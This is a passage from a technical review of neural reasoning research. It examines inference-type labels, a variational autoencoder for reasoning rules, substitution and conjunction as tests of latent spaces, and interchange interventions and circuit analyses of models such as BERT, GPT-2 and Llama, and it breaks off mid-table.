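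The larger problem is that annotators derive the label from the reference conclusion, so it gives the model a hint about the answer. From the two premises about solar energy, one can conclude either that solar energy is a kind of energy that comes from the sun or, more loosely, that a kind of energy comes from the sun. Without a label, a model has to guess which of these the corpus contains, while the label "argument insertion" points to the first. Given the shares of the types, a label carries at most about 2.8 bits, which is far too little to specify a sentence but can be enough to choose between two conclusions that both follow. The gain in BLEU could therefore come from a better guess about which conclusion the annotators saw, with no improvement in reasoning.

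BLEU adds to the difficulty because conclusions share many words with their premises. In the scar example, a model that copied P2 would score about 0.5, not far below T5's scores without labels.

Zhang also had ChatGPT-4o judge whether the conclusions of large T5 violated the premises. ChatGPT-4o accepted 91% of the conclusions when the label came before the premises and 84% when there was no label. The check is useful because it doesn't depend on matching the reference, but a conclusion that only copied a premise would also pass.

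The labels also helped models that had not been trained on them. When the prompt named and described the inference type, GPT-4's BLEU rose from 0.47 to 0.52 and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's from 0.44 to 0.51. A description such as "replacing one argument with another" also makes a model more likely to reuse the premises' wording, which BLEU rewards. One way to separate these explanations would be to give the models labels predicted from the premises alone, because any remaining gain could not come from information about the reference conclusion.

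### Changing only the label

If labels select operations, changing the label while keeping the premises should change the conclusion in a predictable way. Zhang and colleagues tried this with T5-base and the premises about blacktop and asphalt:

| Label | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Argument substitution | the blacktop is made of smooth surface |
| Property inheritance | blacktop has a smooth surface |
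| Argument or predicate generalisation | a blacktop is a kind of asphalt |
| Argument insertion | asphalt concrete blacktop has a smooth surface |
| Frame conjunction | asphalt and blacktop have the same surface |

The label clearly affects the output. Property inheritance gives the intended conclusion. Under argument substitution, the model replaces one argument with another, but the resulting conclusion doesn't make sense, because a road can't be made of "smooth surface". Under the conjunction label, the model should join the two premises with "and", but it joins two nouns and adds a claim found in neither premise.

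Other examples vary just as much in quality. From "seeing requires light" and "reading requires seeing", the substitution label correctly gives "reading requires light". From "a pumpkin contains seeds" and "fruit contains seeds", the frame substitution label gives the false conclusion "fruit is a kind of pumpkin". In the corpus, the premises for substitution often contain the words "is a kind of". The model seems to have learned to associate these words with substitution, and has used them in the conclusion.

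In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues made only this qualitative check, because some premises allow only one conclusion and a proper score would need a new dataset. For the thesis, Zhang applied various labels to each pair of test premises and again asked ChatGPT-4o to judge the results. It judged that 67% of the conclusions did not contradict the premises and 63% matched the requested type. The share that met both criteria could be anywhere from 30% to 63%. Some failures are unavoidable, because a good conclusion of the requested type may not exist. Zhang warns that the judge itself may be unreliable because language models have trouble with logic, and that the manual check of its judgments was not systematic.

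### An autoencoder for rules

In these experiments, the label is part of the text, and T5 can represent the operation anywhere. Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs*, tried to put it in a latent vector, as the role-level autoencoders had done with role-content pairs. They used three tasks:

- mathematical derivation, with seven rules such as differentiation and integration
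- syllogisms, with 24 valid patterns and material from the 2025 work on content effects
- the explanation steps, with the ten inference types

Their variational autoencoder has two BERT encoders and a 32-dimensional latent vector $z$. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, is the decoder. For each problem, a keyword search called BM25 finds 12 similar examples. The "posterior" encoder reads these with their rule and conclusions, and the model averages the resulting vectors. The "prior" encoder reads only the rule $\pi$ and the premises $x$, so it can work without the conclusion $c$. A linear classifier then has to identify the rule from the prior encoder's latent vector. Written as a loss to minimise, the objective is

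$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\pi,x,c|z)\big]+\beta\max\big[\lambda,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|\pi,x,c)\,\|\,p(z|\pi,x)\big)\big]+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rule}}$$

The KL term draws the two encoders' distributions together, and the weight $w$ sets how strongly training pushes the vectors for different rules apart.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of passing $z$ to the decoder's attention. They added it to the keys and values, inserted it as an extra position (as Optimus does), or added it to the queries. In the last design, the score between a query $q$ and the key $k_j$ at position $j$ becomes

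$$(q+z)\cdot k_j=q\cdot k_j+z\cdot k_j$$

so the latent vector changes where the decoder looks. Suppose two positions have equal scores, and $z\cdot k_j$ is 2 for one and 0 for the other. The first position's attention weight rises from 50% to 88%. A rule could in principle use this to direct the decoder to the part of the premise it should copy or change.

The table shows some of the results. The first row is the decoder fine-tuned alone, and "no trained prior" means the model had no trainable prior encoder.

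| Setup | Maths accuracy | Syllogism accuracy | Explanation BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone | 38% | 70% | 0.66 |
| Added to queries, no trained prior | 39% | 92% | 0.64 |
| Added to queries, $w=0.5$ | 66% | 86% | 0.62 |
| Added to queries, $w=1$ | 51% | 33% | 0.61 |
| Extra position, $w=0.5$ | 49% | 85% | 0.60 |
| Extra position, $w=1$ | 23% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Added to keys and values, $w=0.5$ | 28% | 9% | 0.26 |

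Adding $z$ to the queries with $w=0.5$ raised accuracy on mathematics from 38% to 66%. On the explanation steps, no autoencoder beat the decoder alone. The similar examples seem to matter a great deal in mathematics. In the setup without a trained prior, when Zhang and colleagues replaced these examples with random ones during training, accuracy fell from 53% to 6% with $z$ added to the keys and values, and from 39% to 30% with $z$ added to the queries.

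They also plotted the latent vectors for $w=1$ and $w=0.1$. Sentences clustered by rule at the high weight but not at the low one, and Zhang and colleagues inferred that the low-weight network was memorising combinations of words instead of learning rules. This inference is doubtful. The fine-tuning format gives the decoder the rule's name as text, so if the autoencoder keeps that format, as the paper indicates, even a model that followed every rule perfectly might not encode the rules in $z$ unless the classifier forced it to. The plots also show only the two directions along which the vectors vary most, and rules could differ along others.

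Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 1 trained the latent space more strongly to reveal the inference rule, which made the clusters clearer. But the decoder's accuracy fell on both mathematics and syllogisms, for all three ways of passing it the vector.

### The kernel argument

Zhang and colleagues support their design with the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing how training on one example affects the model's output on another. Let $f(a)$ be the output for example $a$, treated for simplicity as a single number, and let $\nabla f(a)$ list how much it changes with each parameter. A small training step on example $b$, with target $c_b$, squared error and step size $\eta$, changes the output for $a$ by approximately

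$$-\eta\,\big(f(b)-c_b\big)\,\nabla f(a)\cdot\nabla f(b)$$

The dot product at the end is the kernel. If it is zero, learning from $b$ leaves the output for $a$ alone.

Under suitable conditions, the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed during training, so the network behaves like kernel regression, a simpler method whose predictions can be written as a formula. Zhang and colleagues argue that each rule has its own kernel and therefore its own space of functions. If the gradients for different rules are at right angles, training on substitution won't affect how the network handles conjunction, and the rules will occupy separate subspaces.

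Zhang and colleagues assume, but do not show, that the gradients for different rules are at right angles, on the grounds that different operations should use different parts of the network. Their regression formula for a rule uses only that rule's kernel, but joint training depends on the kernel between all pairs of examples, including pairs with different rules. Ignoring the pairs with different rules is justified only if their kernel values are already zero, so the argument assumes the separation it is meant to establish.

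A tiny model shows that putting a label in the input is not enough. Let

$$f(x,\pi)=u\cdot\phi(x)+v_\pi$$

where $\phi(x)$ marks which words occur in the premises, $u$ contains a weight for each word and $v_\pi$ is one number for each rule. For two examples with the same rule, the kernel is $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')+1$, whichever rule it is. Every rule therefore has the same kernel. If the premises contain ten different words, their gradients under two different labels have a cosine similarity of $10/11$, or 0.91, which is close to parallel. Even different kernels need not mean different function spaces, since doubling a kernel leaves the space of functions unchanged.

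Zhang acknowledges that the infinite-width assumption may limit the framework's reliability. The formulas also treat conclusions as numerical targets, although the decoder generates sentences one token at a time.

In small T5, gradients from the same inference type were more alike when training included labels. In the autoencoder's last posterior-encoder layer, most cosine similarities between different rules were close to zero with $w=1$, while more were high with $w=0.1$. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, separated the rules more than the attention layers did.

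But if the measured gradients include the classifier's loss, some of this separation is automatic, because that loss pushes the latent vector in a different direction for each rule. Increasing $w$ tenfold makes these pushes ten times as strong.

Complete separation also has no clear benefit. Argument substitution and property inheritance both require finding a term in one premise and replacing it with a term from the other. A model that shared this skill between them would have overlapping gradients, and training on one would improve the other. This would help considerably with property inheritance, which has only about a dozen training examples.

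### Operations or labels

The autoencoder's encoders receive the rule's name as input, and the classifier is trained to predict that same name. The prior encoder can make the classifier perfectly accurate by ignoring the premises and assigning each name a fixed vector, and 32 dimensions are more than enough to do this. The resulting clusters would look just like the ones Zhang and colleagues found, so such clusters show that the latent vector contains the label, but not that it represents what the rule does.

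Changing the variables in the mathematical task tests this more directly. Differentiating $\log K$ with respect to $K$ gives $1/K$, and the rule is the same for any other letter. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on expressions whose variables did not appear in the training expressions. The best autoencoder's accuracy fell from 66% to about 2%, no better than the decoder alone. Its BLEU also fell, from 0.81 to 0.14, so most of the errors involved more than one wrong symbol. What the model had learned about differentiation depended heavily on particular letters.

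Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to study generalisation. They suggest that decoders like theirs tend to retrieve memorised examples. Consistent with this, the decoder's accuracy in mathematics fell once it had more than 2,000 training examples per rule. They suggest that the extra examples may have introduced too much variety. A model that had learned the rule should have improved with more examples, or at least not got worse.

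BLEU scores on the explanation steps can't settle the question for natural language. GPT-2-medium scored 0.59, fairly close to Qwen2.5's 0.66, yet it got none of the syllogisms right. A model can evidently score fairly well by fluently reusing the premises' words. The T5 experiments give somewhat better evidence that labels can affect the operation, because "reading requires light" is a correct substitution and the model produced different sentences for other labels. But the model also wrote that fruit is a kind of pumpkin, so it may often use a label to choose a sentence pattern and then fill that pattern with words from the premises.

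Invented nouns would help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the premises are "a dax is a kind of wug" and "wugs need salt". A model that has learned substitution should conclude that a dax needs salt, although it has no knowledge of daxes. It should also keep the direction right when the premises are reversed, and behave the same way if training used an arbitrary symbol as the label instead of the words "argument substitution".

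## Substitution as a test of a latent space

Substitution can also test a latent space directly, without inference labels. To get a vector for "birds require oxygen" from "animals require oxygen", one can either replace the word and encode the new sentence, or encode the original sentence and then change its vector. If the latent space represents the agent separately, both methods should give the same vector, and the same change should also turn the vector for "animals eat plants" into the vector for "birds eat plants".

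Let $s$ be a sentence with the filler $a$ in some role, and let $s'$ be the same sentence with $b$ in that role. For an encoder $E$, the criterion is that a single operation $g$ satisfies

$$E(s')=g(E(s))$$

for every such sentence. The operation may depend on the role and the two fillers, but not on the rest of the sentence. Without this restriction the test would be empty, because for any one sentence you can subtract $E(s)$ from $E(s')$ and call the difference an edit.

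Tensor product representations, which add up products of fillers and roles, meet the criterion exactly. Changing the subject from "animal" to "bird" replaces one term of the sum, and all the other terms cancel:

$$E(s')-E(s)=\text{bird}\otimes\text{subject}-\text{animal}\otimes\text{subject}=(\text{bird}-\text{animal})\otimes\text{subject}$$

For example, let animal = (1, 0, 0), bird = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and oxygen = (0, 0, 1), with subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the edit is

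$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.2&0\\0.6&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0.6&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand side is the encoding of "birds require oxygen". If the object were water, the second column would differ, but the shift would be the same.

Some useless encoders also meet the criterion. An encoder that gives every sentence the same vector does so with an operation that changes nothing. A plain sum of word vectors does so with the shift bird − animal, although it can't tell "birds eat animals" from "animals eat birds". The test therefore has to include the decoder $D$, which should write the intended sentence after the edit:

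$$D(g(E(s)))=s'$$

A researcher can average $E(s')-E(s)$ over some sentence pairs, add the average to the vectors of other sentences, and read the decoder's output.

### When a substitution is valid

A model can make the edit perfectly and still produce a sentence that doesn't follow. Whether the substitution is valid depends on the words around the term:

| Sentence | From "animals" to "birds" | From "birds" to "animals" |
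|---|---|---|
| All ... can swim | valid | invalid |
| No ... can swim | valid | invalid |
| Some ... can swim | invalid | valid |
| Most ... can swim | invalid | invalid |

The shift from "animals" to "birds" is the same in all four rows, so a system that draws conclusions by editing vectors also needs a way to decide whether an edit is allowed.

Natural logic, which derives inferences from the wording of ordinary sentences, uses monotonicity to determine which substitutions preserve truth. The notation $a\sqsubseteq b$ means that every $a$ is a $b$, and $C(\cdot)$ is a sentence with a gap. The gap is upward monotone if $C(a)$ entails $C(b)$ whenever $a\sqsubseteq b$, so that a more general term can replace a more specific one. It is downward monotone if $C(b)$ entails $C(a)$ whenever $a\sqsubseteq b$. The gap immediately after "some" is upward monotone, the gap after "all" or "no" is downward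 monotone, and the gap after "most" is neither.

Negation reverses the direction of entailment. If some children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. A second negation reverses it again, so "it is false that no penguins can swim" entails "it is false that no birds can swim". To apply these rules, a model has to represent which words fall within the scope of each negation, and role labels don't include this information.

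Substitution is harder to test in explanatory science sentences because most of them have no quantifier. Linguists call a sentence like "ducks lay eggs" a generic. It counts as true even though drakes, which are male ducks, lay none, so substituting "drakes" for "ducks" produces a false sentence. "Animals require oxygen" has the same form, but substituting "birds" for "animals" produces a true one. Readers can tell the two cases apart because of what they know about eggs and oxygen, but a rule that treats every generic as an "all" sentence will sometimes produce false conclusions.

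Substitution can also fail in reports of belief. A pupil who believes that animals require oxygen, but thinks that birds are not animals, may not believe that birds require oxygen. Even two names for the same thing can't always be swapped. Someone can believe that the morning star is a planet without believing that the evening star is one, although both are Venus. In each case, the roles inside the reported clause are the same as in an ordinary statement.

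### Swapping codes in T5VQVAE

Zhang and colleagues substituted codes by hand in T5VQVAE, the autoencoder that stores one code per token. They encoded two premises, replaced the codes for an argument or verb in one with codes from the other, and decoded the result. The premises "a shark is a kind of fish" and "a fish is a kind of aquatic animal" yielded "a shark is a kind of aquatic animal". They had first tried changing codes in a version trained to write conclusions, but one change produced "a boy is a kind of young object". They inferred that the reasoning had taken place in the encoder.

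The evidence for the swaps is ten examples of argument and verb substitution, which Zhang and colleagues published without a success rate. One of the ten failed. Given that marine fossils are fossils of water animals and that marine fossils occur in mountains, the model should have concluded that fossils of water animals occur in mountains, but it wrote "marine fossils are fossils of marine animals".

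Some of the successful swaps also show why faithful editing and valid inference need separate scores. One premise said that a desert is low in available water, and the model correctly changed "water" to "ground water". "Low in" creates a downward context, so the conclusion follows. Another premise said that flowing can be a transfer of energy, and the model changed "energy" to "heat". This swap also replaces a general term with a specific one, but in an upward context, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises don't rule out that flowing transfers only electrical energy. Because the edit was faithful and the conclusion happens to be true, both a casual reader and a comparison with a reference sentence could miss the error.

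Zhang and colleagues chose which codes to swap, so the examples can't show whether the model can distinguish valid swaps from invalid ones. They acknowledge that they did not fully explore reasoning with quantifiers. The swaps are also a weak test of binding, because a code's role in T5VQVAE seems to come mainly from its position in the sequence.

### Whether models respect the direction

Earlier work on natural logic tested whether models recognize the direction of entailment. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) uses 2,678 sentence pairs, built for the study, that differ in one noun, such as "plants" and "flowers". A model had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. In 1,202 pairs, the noun falls within the scope of "not", which reverses the answer.

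A BERT model trained on SNLI, a large general collection of such pairs, scored 94.4% on the pairs without "not" and 2.2% on the pairs with it. A score this far below chance means that the model had learned how the nouns were related but treated negated sentences like positive ones. It had little training data from which to learn the difference, because only 38 SNLI examples have negation in both sentences.

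Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT further on some of the negated pairs and tested it on negated pairs with different nouns. It now scored 90%. Memorising noun pairs from the new training data would not have helped, because none of those pairs occurred in the test.

However, a baseline that ignores word order scored 95.5% on the same test. Every pair in the extra training and test data contains "not", so a model could pass by always reversing its answer, even without detecting the negation. The baseline's accuracy on SNLI fell from 79% to 66%, which fits this explanation. BERT's stayed at about 90%, so BERT probably learned something more specific.

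Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, measured two things at once. Sensitivity is how often a model changes its answer when the correct answer changes. The second measure is how often it changes its answer when the correct answer stays the same, and a robust model keeps this rate low. For changes to the pair of nouns, the results include:

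| Model | Answer changes when it should | Answer changes when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on SNLI | 35% | 34% |
| RoBERTa trained on MNLI | 61% | 34% |
| RoBERTa with extra monotonicity training | 75% | 28% |

BERT changed its answer almost as often after an irrelevant change as after a relevant one. RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, did better with nouns, but it mostly failed to change its answer when Rozanova and colleagues switched the surrounding context from upward to downward monotone. Additional training on HELP, a dataset with examples of monotonicity, improved both measures for nouns and the response to context.

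Scores on SNLI, an ordinary benchmark, showed the opposite pattern. RoBERTa's score fell from 93% to 74% after the extra training, and InfoBERT, which had the highest score at 95%, was among the models with low sensitivity to context. So of two models with similar benchmark scores, one may follow the direction of substitution while the other largely ignores it. These models are old, but both measures would work just as well on newer ones.

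### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Correct answers don't reveal how a model reached them. Geiger and colleagues therefore wrote the simplest algorithm that solves their task and asked whether BERT's internal states behave like the algorithm's variables. The algorithm works out which of the two nouns is more general and stores the result in a variable $R$. If the sentences contain "not", it reverses $R$. It then uses $R$ to choose its answer.

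An interchange intervention compares the algorithm with the network in the following steps:

1. Choose a base pair, such as "these are not trees" and "these are not elms". The step from "trees" to "elms" goes from general to specific, and "not" makes it valid, so the answer is that the second sentence follows.
2. Choose a source pair, such as "this is a pug" and "this is a dog", where the step goes from specific to general.
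3. Run the algorithm on the base pair, but give $R$ its value from the source pair. Because of "not", the answer changes to "does not follow".
4. Run BERT on both pairs. Copy the vector at one chosen location from the source run into the base run, and let BERT finish.
5. Check whether BERT gives the answer that the algorithm gave in step 3.

For a base example $i$, a source example $j$ and a location $L$, the requirement is

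$$\text{BERT}_{L(i)\to L(j)}(i)=\text{Algorithm}_{R(i)\to R(j)}(i)$$

If this holds for every choice of $i$ and $j$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It predicts the network's output after interventions as well as on ordinary inputs, while leaving out most of the network's detail. The equation has the same form as the criterion for editing vectors, since both require two ways of computing a result to agree.

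Swapping two matching values is also informative. If the base and source pairs both go from general to specific, copying the vector should change nothing, even though the nouns differ. If the location contained the nouns instead of the relation between them, this check would often fail.

Geiger and colleagues considered 36 locations, three tokens in each of BERT's twelve layers, and selected the noun in the second sentence at layer 3. They ran about 7 million interventions there, one for every ordered pair of examples. The equation did not hold across the whole dataset, but a search found four subsets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, within which BERT always matched the algorithm. If the interventions had random effects, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 examples would be below $10^{-8}$.

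The match is narrow, though it isn't a coincidence. The largest subset contains under 4% of the data and 13 of the 69 more specific nouns, and the researchers found it by searching the results. Random effects are also an easy alternative to rule out. A network with several local rules for groups of related nouns could produce the same subsets without a general variable for which noun is more specific. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "partially embeds" a theory of these inferences, which seems right. They add that the relation might be stored elsewhere for other examples, so the rest of the data doesn't show that BERT lacks it.

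Deleting information is another kind of intervention, and it can be misleading. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, trained linear probes to find the relation between two nouns and the monotonicity of their context. They removed the directions the probes used, trained new probes, and repeated this until the probes did no better than guessing. In one RoBERTa model, removing the noun relation cut probe accuracy from 81% to 40%. The model's accuracy on the inference task stayed at about 80%, even when they removed both features.

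Despite this result, the model may use one or both of the features that determine the answer. Removing the directions for the answer itself lowered the same model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, although its final classifier certainly needs information about the answer. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the vectors contain the same information many times over and that the procedure removes too little of it.

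They then did the reverse, keeping only the directions the probes had found. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the noun relation, but directions for monotonicity helped little more than random ones. Three random directions were sometimes enough to match the full model, while other random choices gave much lower accuracy. A single random control could therefore understate or overstate a direction's importance.

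### Circuits for syllogisms and abstract rules

More recent studies start from a language model and work out which of its parts produce an inference. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium on prompts of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random letters. This is substitution in its strictest form, with A replacing B in the second premise. The measure is how much higher the model scores C than B:

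$$\delta=\text{logit}(C)-\text{logit}(B)$$

To find the parts involved, they changed the second B to a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises. They then restored individual internal states from the original run.

In the mechanism they found, early attention heads push the model towards B, because B followed "A are" earlier in the prompt. Other heads detect that B occurs twice. A head in layer 11 then writes a signal against B at the position of C, and later heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where C becomes more likely than B. The mechanism doesn't put A where B was. Kim and colleagues describe it as error correction, and say that it differs from how a human expert would apply a rule of inference.

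They tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of attention heads with their averages. Disabling the heads in the circuit reduced $\delta$, and keeping only those heads restored the model's full performance. The same held after they changed letters to numbers or "all ... are" to "each ... is". By this test, the circuit is necessary and sufficient for these prompts.

With real words, the circuit was still necessary. It was also sufficient when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "all people are blond". To test for the influence of world knowledge, Kim and colleagues changed only the subject A, which has no bearing on whether C or B is correct. The average drop in $\delta$ was 0.00 with letters and 0.66 with words, about three times the original value. However, the standard deviation with letters was 0.64, so changing the letter did affect $\delta$ on individual prompts,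 but the effects cancelled out in the average.

Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Medium on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions. Its accuracy ranged from 4% to 84% and reached 60% on only four forms. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. Llama 3.2 1B and the larger Pythia models showed similar suppression, while Qwen2.5 suppressed the repeated term at the last token instead.

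These tests include no invalid arguments. An example would be "All birds are animals. Some animals are mammals. Therefore, all birds are". The repeated term is again in the same two positions, so a circuit that simply suppresses it would favour "mammals", and the conclusion would be false. If GPT-2 did this, the circuit would complete valid syllogisms well but would not check whether an argument is valid. Comparing C with B can't detect the difference, because C is always the right choice in a valid syllogism of this kind.

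In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a variable. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made from arbitrary tokens, then an incomplete third example. The pattern was either ABA, where the last item repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

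Their main experiment separates the variable from the token that fills it. These two prompts, invented here for illustration, have the same answer:

| Pattern | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup tree cup; lamp road lamp; sun door | sun |
| ABB | tree cup cup; road lamp lamp; door sun | sun |

The test copies an internal state from the ABB run into the ABA run. The answer remains "sun" if the state records the token "sun", but becomes "door" if it records "repeat the second item". Yang and colleagues scored each state by how far copying it shifted the logits from the first answer to the second. If the logit for "door" was 3 points below that for "sun" before the copy and 2 points above it afterwards, the score would be 5.

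In early layers, the states that carried the variable were at the last item of each completed example, where attention heads compared that item with the earlier ones. In middle layers, they were at the end of the prompt, where other heads predicted which variable should come next. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the pattern the same and swapped the tokens in the last example. They found that later heads look up the token belonging to the predicted variable. They report from ablation experiments that this three-stage mechanism is necessary and sufficient for the task.

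The vectors from the early heads were also more alike for two tokens with the same variable than for two identical tokens. Substitution needs this, because an operation on the variable will then work for any filler. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) identifies three candidate heads of the same kind in the first layer of a model trained for the purpose, so the mechanism doesn't seem to require a model with 70 billion parameters. But the variables in these studies only record which item repeats which, and neither study shows that a model has a comparable variable for "agent" that works across different verbs.

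### Scoring and controls

A substitution test should count an edit as successful only if it changes the target role and leaves everything else intact. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone attempts 200 swaps of "animals" for "birds". In 180 of the outputs the target role has changed, and in 120 of those 180 the rest of the sentence is intact. Reporting the first number alone gives a success rate of 90%. The joint success rate is

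$$\frac{120}{200}=60\%$$

With 200 trials, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 53% to 67%. Running the autoencoder on the same sentences without an edit would also help. If it reproduces only 150 of the 200 correctly, many of the failed swaps probably come from the decoder, regardless of the latent space's geometry.

The test needs two kinds of new sentences. In the easier kind, the swap from "animals" to "birds" is familiar from training, but the rest of the sentence is new. In the harder kind, the role-filler combination is new, as when "hedgehog" appears in the training data as an object but never as a subject. Only the harder kind can distinguish a tensor product from a scheme that assigns an unrelated vector to each role-filler pair.

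The next control is to move the sentence's representation in random directions. These moves should be the same length as the real edit, since any large enough move can change a sentence. There should be many of them, given how much the random results of Rozanova and colleagues varied. If the real edit succeeds 60% of the time and the best of 100 random directions succeeds 2% of the time, the direction matters. A direction for some other edit, such as "plants" to "trees", is a stricter control because it stays in the part of the space that sentences occupy.

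The last comparison is with a model that has the same prediction or reconstruction loss but was not trained on roles. T5VQVAE reproduces sentences far more accurately than Optimus, so it would probably do better on a substitution test even if its latent space were no better organised. Matching the loss removes this advantage. If the role-trained model scores 60% and the matched model 58%, role training has added little, even if it produced clearly separated clusters.

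Validity needs a separate score from faithfulness, on sentences with "all", "some", "no" and "not". A system that makes every requested edit perfectly would score 100% on faithfulness but get every invalid substitution wrong. The two rates that Rozanova and colleagues measured would work well, because a model can't do well on both by always accepting substitutions or always refusing them.

### Passing and failing

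Passing a simple version of the test isn't enough to show that a model has a general substitution operation, because the conclusion may have been in its training data. The test should therefore include new combinations, invented nouns and premises that contradict common knowledge. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 correctly completed all of the syllogisms that used letters as terms, but only 70% of the syllogisms with false premises.

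Even a perfect score on edits doesn't show whether the model makes such edits when it reasons. In T5VQVAE, the researchers made the substitution, and the decoder only had to write out the result. Interchange interventions address this objection better, because they change a state that the model itself computed and then let the model finish the inference.

Is passing at least necessary? For reasoning, it isn't. Consider a code that describes a sentence with two numbers. The first is 1 if the agent is an animal and −1 if it is a plant. The second is the first number multiplied by the tense, with 1 for past and −1 for present:

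| Agent | Past | Present |
|---|---|---|
| animal | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| plant | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A model can recover both features exactly, since multiplying the two numbers gives the tense. But changing the agent from animal to plant requires adding (−2, −2) in the past and (−2, 2) in the present, so no single vector works for both tenses. A model could therefore reason flawlessly with this code and still fail any test based on adding a vector. GPT-2's suppression circuit is a related example from a real model, since it produces the conclusion a substitution would give without substituting anything.

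One reply is to allow more operations. In this code, multiplying both numbers by −1 changes the agent and keeps the tense in every case, so the code meets the original criterion with a different $g$. This is reasonable, but if $g$ can be any function, every encoder that gives different sentences different vectors will pass. The function can look up the sentence a vector stands for, replace the word, and return the new sentence's vector. All the structure would then be in $g$, and the vectors could be assigned to sentences at random.

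Much less flexible functions can cause the same problem. In a space with 32 dimensions, one sentence pair determines a shift, so every further pair tests it. A general linear map plus a shift has 1,056 adjustable numbers and can fit 33 sentence pairs perfectly, as long as the starting vectors are in general position. With 4,096 dimensions, it can fit 4,097 pairs. A perfect fit to a few thousand edits in a large model would therefore mean nothing by itself. The same applies to causal abstraction if researchers can choose any mapping between the network's states and the algorithm's variables.

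Researchers can guard against this by choosing a simple class of operations in advance, fitting them on few examples and testing them on new combinations. A lookup table fails on new combinations because it has no entries for them. Running the same procedure on a network with random weights shows how much of the success comes from the fitting. Reasonable people could still disagree about which class is simple enough, since some might accept only shifts and others any linear map. Reporting results for both, with the number of examples each needed, would let readers judge.

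A failed shift test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because it rules out only one simple code at one location. The researcher may have looked at the wrong layer, or the model may store the role in several places and restore it from another copy after the edit, much as RoBERTa kept its accuracy after losing the directions that the probes had found. The failure may not matter to someone who only wants correct conclusions, but it matters a great deal for semantic representation learning, which aims for a code that people can edit.

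## Conjunction as a test of a latent space

Conjunction requires a latent vector to represent two statements at once. A latent code that handles every substitution correctly can still fail at this, because a substitution changes only one part of a single statement.

### What "and" can join

"And" can join whole statements, predicates or arguments. In simple cases, the joined sentence expands into two shorter ones:

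| What "and" joins | Example | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | dogs bark and cats purr | dogs bark; cats purr |
| Predicates | ducks swim and fly | ducks swim; ducks fly |
| Arguments | dogs and cats need water | dogs need water; cats need water |

To reach Zhang's conclusion that both animals and birds require oxygen, a reader must first substitute "birds" for "animals" and then join the two arguments. A model that gets the conclusion wrong may have failed at either step, so a test of conjunction alone should supply "birds require oxygen" as a premise.

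Some sentences with joined arguments can't be expanded into one sentence per argument. "Anna and Ben met" does not yield "Anna met", because the verb applies to the pair as a group. Likewise, "hydrogen and oxygen form water" does not imply "oxygen forms water". Other verbs allow both readings, as in "Anna and Ben lifted the table", which could describe one joint lift or two separate ones. Role labels don't always distinguish these cases, because a labeller can mark "Anna and Ben" as a single filler in both "Anna and Ben met" and "Anna and Ben slept", though only the second expands into two sentences.

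Joining predicates can also differ from joining statements. Some numbers are even and some numbers are odd, but no numbers are even and odd.

### Conditions on a latent "and"

For sentences that do expand, one can ask for an operation $g$ that takes the vectors of two statements and returns a vector for their conjunction. Writing $A\wedge B$ for "A and B", the operation should satisfy three conditions:

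- Each part follows from the whole, so $A\wedge B$ entails $A$ and also entails $B$.
- Order is irrelevant, so $A\wedge B$ is equivalent to $B\wedge A$.
- Repetition adds nothing, so $A\wedge A$ is equivalent to $A$.

These three conditions are not quite enough. Suppose an operation returns $A$ when both inputs are $A$ and a contradiction whenever they differ. This operation is useless, but it meets all three conditions because in logic a contradiction entails everything. A fourth condition rules it out: any statement that entails both $A$ and $B$ must also entail $A\wedge B$.

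"Equivalent" means having the same consequences, and the vectors may differ. An autoencoder must give "dogs bark and cats purr" and "cats purr and dogs bark" different vectors because it has to reproduce each sentence word for word. In everyday English, order can also suggest a sequence of events, as in "Anna fell ill and went to hospital", but this mostly doesn't happen with general facts about dogs and cats.

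To test an operation on vectors, we need a rule for which statements a vector entails. Suppose each statement has its own direction, and a vector entails the statement if it scores at least 1 along that direction. Let the vector for "birds have wings" score 1 for that statement and 0.6 for "birds fly", so that it entails only the first. Adding the vector to itself doubles both scores, raising the second to 1.2. If addition represented conjunction, repeating "birds have wings" would therefore entail that birds fly.

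Addition can also lose a part of the conjunction. If the second statement's vector scores −0.5 for "birds have wings", the sum scores only 0.5, which is too low to count as asserting it. Averaging loses a part more easily, because a second statement that scores 0 is enough to halve the score to 0.5. Averaging two copies of a statement gives the same statement, but repetition still matters when the list includes other statements. For example, the average of $A$, $A$ and $B$ gives $A$ two thirds of the weight.

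| Operation | Parts follow | Order irrelevant | Repetition adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
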